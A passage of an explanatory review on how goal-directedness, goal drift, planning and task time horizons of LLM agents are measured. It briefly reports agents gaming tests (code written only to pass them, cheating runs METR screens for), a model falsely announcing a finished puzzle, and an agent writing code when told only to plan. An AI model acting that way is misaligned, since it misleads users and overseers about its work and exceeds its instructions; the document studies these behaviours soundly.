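A low score can also come from lack of ability. A mouse with poor eyesight would often turn the wrong way while doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

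$R$ is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower. Suppose random choices would produce towers averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would produce 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. The model would score 0.5. A weak model that does as well as it can scores 1, so it can score much higher than a strong model that doesn't.

It is difficult to estimate how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities, so Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. It could measure any block, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, and the researchers told it that repeated measurements would help. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the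 errors from that test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, then calculated how tall the towers would have been if the model had picked the two blocks that seemed tallest given those errors.

Most models fell short of this standard. Each took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The researchers found that longer input didn't explain the decline. Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

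In another task, the models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them despite random disturbances. None performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on using their ability, because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building alone but no better than the others in the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and this order broadly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower after it fell. This is some reason to think that the score reflects a stable property of a model.

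The experiment measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead. Similarly, a person who does a job carelessly because they want to go home still has a goal. Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often invented the environment's replies. We can infer little from the scores about the systems of late 2026, but the method would still work on them.

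### Looking inside a model on a grid

These measures all rely on behaviour, and a wrong move can mean either that the system is not pursuing the goal or that it is pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining a model's internal states.

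In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. A standard search algorithm supplied the optimal moves for comparison. The model made an optimal move every time on open grids but only about two thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving up and to the right.

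The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt mostly governed its behaviour, but an association from training also had some influence.

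The researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict a particular fact from another model's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes an input. Some probes used the activations to predict what was at a given position on the grid. The best kind was right about 70% of the time. Its average error in locating the model and the goal was less than two squares, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at locating walls. Other probes predicted the model's coming moves. After the model had reasoned, they identified its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted five moves in a row only about 7% of the time, although guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

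Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against these reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but 58% is probably an overestimate. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would count as correct by chance even on an unrelated map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did, at about 87% against 82.5%. The researchers got a higher figure by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. They also couldn't show that the decoded information controls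 the model's choices. Those choices didn't change when the researchers altered activations at a single layer in the places where the probes had worked. They changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at other places in the input.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are aimed at MEG. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is equally good for reaching the black hole. MEG is zero in the first case, and also in the second if both paths have the same value. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours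 are equally goal-directed. This seems a fairly minor problem, because MacDermott and colleagues explicitly say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness, and an observer can get more evidence by testing the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how to describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. The same movements fit all three goals, and one can always describe a goal in more detail. They also note that the usual calculations treat everything around the agent as a passive environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises for agents that work with people or with other agents.

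They don't expect examining a system's internals to help identify its goals, because different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals "are not directly encoded", but they admit that the result might reflect the limits of their classifier.

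The grid study counts against the more general version of this conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard compared the weights of many separately trained networks, whereas the grid study probed the activations of one model at work and recovered the approximate position of the goal. Networks may have no common format for goals, but information about a goal can still be readable within one of them. However, any system that processes the map might represent where the goal square is, whether or not it is trying to get there, so the evidence that the model is trying still comes mostly from its moves.

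Probing doesn't settle how to describe the goal either, since "reach the goal square" and "write the move that a good player would write" fit most of the data equally well. But experiments can rule out some descriptions. "Reach the goal square" and "collect the things that matter in games" both predict that the model will go for a key that opens a door, but only the second predicts that it will still go for the key when the door is gone. The researchers chose which descriptions to compare, but they didn't control how often the model went for the useless key.

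Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a goal-directedness score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, and that "does it have a goal?" can't be answered until someone specifies the goal and the comparison. Some answers are still better than others, because only some predict what the system will do in a new situation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions, though they would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

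### Keeping to a goal over a long run

The grid runs were short, but people give LLM agents jobs that last for hours. Over that time, the original instruction becomes a small part of the context or remains only in a summary. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal during such a long run.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news reports and stakeholder emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but did not order them to change course. The drift score compares a model's spending under this pressure with its spending in a run without it. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score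 is 0.2. When the prompt simply gave profit as the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which described profit as the "one and only goal", reduced drift considerably. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to care about. Some of this drift may therefore come from a trained aim competing with the assigned goal.

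Drift was harder to prevent when the prompt told the model to pursue profit for a while and then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse most models did at switching. To test whether context length was responsible, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower. They then restored the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these strings. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

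*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. Over 30 rounds of pressure, all of them except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to the goal almost perfectly. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and had a newer model take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

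The takeover test is useful because "maximise profit" and "continue in the same way as the transcript so far" predict the same behaviour in an ordinary run, where the transcript is full of profitable trades. They predict different behaviour only when the transcript shows someone else's mistakes. In that case, what Orseau and colleagues call the device explanation fit the behaviour of Qwen3-235B better, while the agent explanation fit that of GPT-5.1 better. A model can therefore look goal-directed for a long time mainly because it started well.

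Recent systems drift very little from their task on ordinary work. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from written specifications, in runs of about 1,000 model calls. The scaffold compacted the context several times during a run. The researchers sampled actions from the logs and had a language model judge whether each one still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions did. On the largest jobs, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter of the run, so forgetting doesn't explain its lapses. In most of them, it broke rules about how to work, such as by writing code when it had been told only to plan. Late in the large jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its original plan in almost 9% of actions, but nearly all of those actions still served the goal, as one would expect of a system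 that pursues an outcome rather than following a script.

A language model made these judgements, and nobody pressured the agents to do something else. Agents can also stay on task without succeeding, and the best system scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games worked as specified. These results don't show whether competence at such long jobs implies that an agent wants anything beyond them.

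Agents show a different weakness when a goal involves a number. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to find a given number of distinct items in a software project, such as files matching a description, and checked every item independently. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts in each condition when the target was 100.

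An agent that stops at 70 when its target is 100 may have lost track of its progress rather than stopped caring about the target. Cai and colleagues tested scaffold changes that bear on this, using simpler agents on tasks made up of small repairs and checks. When the scaffold prevented the agents from stopping before they reached the target, they still didn't complete a single task. Another version kept a list of finished items and directed the agent to the next one, and success rose to between 25% and 50%. If the agents had merely been giving up early, preventing them from stopping should have helped. Much of the problem seems to have been that they lost track of what they had done, which a scaffold can correct by keeping the record for them.

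### Whether predicting text can produce a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with Patel that language models have no substantive goals. According to the summary in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a substantive goal involves changing the external world, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token. Training corrects the model when it fails to match what a person wrote, but does not show whether an action had good or bad consequences. The model therefore has no standard by which an action could be right or wrong.

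This is a fair description of the first stage of training, and it agrees with MacDermott and colleagues' warning against looking for a model's goals in its own text. But knowing what a system was trained on isn't enough to know what it does. A network trained only to predict the moves of expert Go players would tend to make winning moves, and we could predict many of them by assuming that it wants to win. That assumption would fail in positions that experts never reach, and testing the network there would show how much it had learned besides imitation.

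The more direct reply is that developers now train models to do more than predict text. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) responded that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which "the episode is a token long", and that it can help a model learn from real outcomes later. When developers train coding agents, an episode can be an entire repair, and the reward depends on whether the repaired program works, so this training meets Sutton's demand for feedback from consequences. Zhu and colleagues found that such training mostly improves recovery from mistakes. This also fits the view that these agents pursue goals, since a system that pursues an outcome should be able to reach it after something goes wrong.

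But rewarding an outcome doesn't guarantee that the model pursues it. A reward for passing tests favours anything that makes tests pass, including a habit of writing code that satisfies the tests and does little else. This habit may look the same as trying to write a working program until the tests are poor or missing. This is again the problem of describing the goal, and it matters in practice here because the user wanted a working program.

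Sutton could also reply that a model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the consequences of its actions in use. In a separate interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and describes plans for agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Some people think a real goal has to arise within a system through this kind of learning. But an agent that never learns from its work can still keep trying until the tests pass, and these experiments measure that persistence.

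## Planning, tool use and unfamiliar environments

An agent can pursue a goal persistently but badly. To plan, it needs a model of what its actions do, a way to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and the ability to revise that sequence when something goes wrong.

Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the player rearranges blocks into stacks, shows why the search matters. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reprints instructions that let the player pick up a block, unstack it from another block, put it down, or stack it on another block, handling only one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the player puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom. If the player clears A and puts it on B first, B can't move to C until A comes off again. The efficient solution is to put C on the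 table, then B on C, then A on B, and finding it requires looking beyond the next step.

A conventional planning program searches through sequences of actions whose effects engineers have specified. An LLM agent plans mostly in text. It learned in training what commands and moves usually do, and the prompt may add rules. It writes out a plan, often after considering and rejecting others, and makes the first tool call. When the result enters the prompt, the model can compare it with what the plan assumed and write a new plan.

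In many tests of planning, the model has to give a complete plan in a single answer. These tests measure how well it predicts and searches, but not how well it revises a plan. Most of the early evidence that language models can't plan came from tests of this kind.

### Puzzles with disguised names

The best-known sceptical experiments are by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave up to 600 Blocksworld problems to GPT-3, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and the open model BLOOM. No problem had more than five blocks, and most needed eight actions or fewer. All three models did poorly. The problems weren't trivial for people either, who found the shortest plan 70% of the time in a preliminary test.

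The group turned these problems into a public benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), and later added results for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than the other model they reported but fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests. They concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

A model might also solve Blocksworld problems by recalling similar ones, because the puzzle is decades old and appears in many textbooks. To check for this, the researchers created Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the meaningful names with nonsensical ones (*LLMs as Planning Formalizers*, 2025). Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, but the rules stay the same. The change doesn't affect a conventional planner, which never used the meanings of the words.

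Disguising the puzzles made a large difference to language models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that ordinary models had consistently done badly on the disguised puzzles since the benchmark's release. OpenAI's o1 models, among the first trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 41% of 600 disguised problems after seeing one worked example. They solved 37% of a version with randomised names and no example. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 averaged 82 seconds on the first version and 111 on the second.

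The disguise is a good test of whether a model depends on familiar words, but failing it is less clear evidence that the model can't plan. People would also find the puzzle harder if "attack" meant "pick up", because they would have to keep checking the definitions. And 41% was already far too high for a system that could only repeat solutions to familiar puzzles.

Newer models have overturned these results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested Gemini-3-flash on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. It averaged 97% unaided, and its scores on the four sets varied by only about one percentage point, so the disguise hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but it scored 100% on three sets and over 90% on the fourth when a system of agents translated each problem into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems,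 for a conventional planner to solve.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested language models on harder problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition, in both standard and disguised form. The researchers generated new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them, and checked every plan with separate software. The best language models rivalled Scorpion Maidu, a planner that had won a track in the competition, and some of their valid plans were several hundred steps long. The claim that language models can't plan even when they know the rules was therefore out of date by the end of 2025.

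### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple researchers made a similar sceptical case in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. In one of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, so eight disks take 255. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle only 18.2% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed with nine disks.

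Some critics suspected that random sampling was the cause. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an error becomes more likely as the list of moves gets longer. But when the Apple researchers switched the randomness off, R1 did worse. It collapsed at eight disks and, in Blocks World (their version of Blocksworld), at size 4 instead of size 30. Models also failed on puzzles with much shorter solutions, including a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves and a Checker Jumping puzzle that takes 24.

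*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. A Blocks World problem has a much shorter solution, but there are many options at each step, and finding the shortest plan is computationally hard. The paper also describes a preliminary test in which several of the same models nearly always succeeded at writing a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves.

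The rebuttal is right that listing hundreds of Hanoi moves is mostly a test of careful execution. But its own test isn't a good test of planning either, because the standard program for Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory. The failure at 11 moves in River Crossing is harder to dismiss, because neither the length of the answer nor random sampling explains it well.

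The missing feedback matters more for LLM agents. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct, but the next put a large disk on a smaller one. The model continued with invalid moves until, at what it numbered move 63, it announced that all the disks had reached their destination. In an agent loop, the software could have rejected the first illegal move, and the model could have reconsidered. An agent that can run code could also have written and run a program to solve the puzzle.

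*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reports plans of several hundred steps that models produced without feedback. These plans solve different puzzles from the one R1 failed, so they aren't a direct retest, but they are longer than the 255 moves R1 needed. Solutions of that length are therefore no longer generally beyond the best models.

### Games that come without instructions

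In all of these puzzles, the prompt explains the actions, the rules and the goal. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to discover them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark for this ability, launched in March 2026, with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so speed doesn't matter.

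Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes represent or how to win. A new player might press each key to see what moves, guess that they control one of the shapes, then touch other shapes to find out which are obstacles. The first level is easy enough to reveal the basic idea, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation sorts the abilities involved into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

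The designers tried to make sure that knowledge of other games wouldn't help. They used no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys. (In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a model's habit of collecting keys influenced its moves.) They also checked whether one short program could solve two of the games, which would suggest that those two were too similar. Beyond the introductory levels, random play was not supposed to win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

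The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI system used, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

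This rule penalises blind search. A 2025 preview of the benchmark ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a system could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. With that many steps, a program can map much of a game by trial and error.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some untrained people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

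At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a human, would have scored 6.7%. The best models of early 2026 therefore weren't completing even the introductory levels efficiently, although some could already produce long plans for puzzles with stated rules.

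### How scores rose from under 1% to 100%

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This surprised its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the benchmark's scaffold. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the history grew too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

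According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. It has since begun to report results from two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and selects which notes to carry forward. In the other, called a provider adapter, the scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

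On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In an adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games.

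In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results for the leading models as of early December:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
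| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |

Smaller models have also made progress. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. It tested guesses about the games' rules with short batches of moves, and kept files listing the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It did no training on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and files.

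### Whose planning the two scores measure

The adapter only preserves the model's earlier reasoning and observations. It contains no rules or strategies for the games, so the 100% result is evidence about the model's own planning.

This makes the adapter different from a scaffold designed with the games in mind. When the foundation prepared the benchmark, it hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on other games. With one scaffold, from a team at Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The improvement came from a strategy that people had supplied, which didn't carry over to the second game. The adapter, by contrast, helped across a set of games that the foundation keeps private.

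*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a scaffold that falls somewhere in between. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The model discovers the rules by following a method that people chose. With Claude models, the system scored 99% on the public games in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without such help. The 99% somewhat overstates the system's ability, because the public games are easier and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, it suggests that models at the time could infer the rules of most games if they were made to work systematically.

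*ARC-AGI-3*'s distinction between the player and the game also helps in interpreting the 100% result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts a game as a different environment if its description, images or available actions change, and compares agents only when these stay fixed. Under this rule, the adapter changes the agent but not the environment, because the games and legal moves are the same. The 100% is then a fair result for the agent as a whole.

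The 70.3% measures how well the model can plan when it has to rely on notes it chose to write. Human testers didn't have this handicap because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Fable 5.2's higher score shows that models differ in this ability, and that the best-scoring model with an adapter isn't necessarily the best without one.

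The detailed results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that most of the gap is due to memory. With its reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard setup (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Thinking harder about each move couldn't make up for losing the record of earlier ones. Oddly, in the standard setup the model did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps.

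People who think real agency must not depend on a scaffold can reasonably prefer the standard score. Even that score is more than a hundred times what any model achieved in March, so models have become much better at figuring out an unfamiliar game and planning in it.

The games remain simpler than most unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that each has a definite way to win. The standing prompt at launch told models that they were playing a game and should win. A model therefore had to find out what counted as winning, but was given winning as its goal. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, found Astra's ability to build symbolic models of the games impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called its robustness the key unknown and expected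 many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Choosing and combining tools

A tool call is text, so writing one in the right format shows very little, even though some people treat tool use as the point at which a language model becomes an agent. There is better evidence of planning when the model has to choose between tools by predicting what each will do, and when the result of one call changes what it does next.

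A fixed script that calls tools fails this test even if its calls are perfect. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. The program plans nothing, because those people had already done the planning, and it would have no useful moves for a new game. The fixed workflow for auth.ts likewise follows its programmer's plan. An observer can tell such a script from an agent by changing what a tool returns. The agent should adapt its next call to the new result, while the script will make the same call regardless.

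GPT-6 Astra could do more in one of the games when it had tools. ARC Prize also ran it in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. Nobody had told it that the game contained combat or patrols. It had to notice that its existing tools were inadequate, work out what a new one should do, and combine the results.

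Smaller models can also do some of this. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a system from Tufa Labs in which a small open model treats each game as a programming problem and plays by writing and running Python code.

When a language model writes a problem in PDDL and a conventional planner solves it, the tool does part of the planning. The model describes what the actions do, and the planner searches for a plan. This is good evidence that the combined system can plan, but weak evidence that the model could search for a plan on its own. Ordinary code also did the searching in Astra's programs for the maze, but the model contributed more there, because it had discovered the rules, written the search program and decided when to use it.

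Everyday computer use tests the same abilities in a less tidy setting, because an agent has to move between programs designed for people. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra was much less reliable with ordinary software than in the games, where it scored almost 100% with the adapter. This gives some support to Marcus's expectation, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show that open-endedness caused the gap.

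## How much work agents can do without help

Most paid work requires an agent to plan, as a puzzle does, and also to stay reliable for hours or days. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The time horizon is not how long the agent can run by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

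### From timed experts to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

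METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of the professionals' 558 attempts succeeded.

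METR then runs each agent several times on each task and counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the agent has to reach a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each agent:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

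Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When $t=h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability reaches 80% when $\beta(\log h-\log t)=\log 4$, which gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

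An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues estimate a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over that period the longest horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs on a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. An employer could rely on the agent for the tasks in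 the first group, but would need more than the horizon to know which tasks those are.

METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The figures apply only to the kinds of work METR tested. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and when it tested operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

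### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best agents precisely. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A few weeks later it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated. When an agent succeeds at almost every task, it is hard to estimate how long a task would have to be for the agent to fail half the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

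On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

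The results were weaker where the work needed judgement. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing evaluations, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are only a few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

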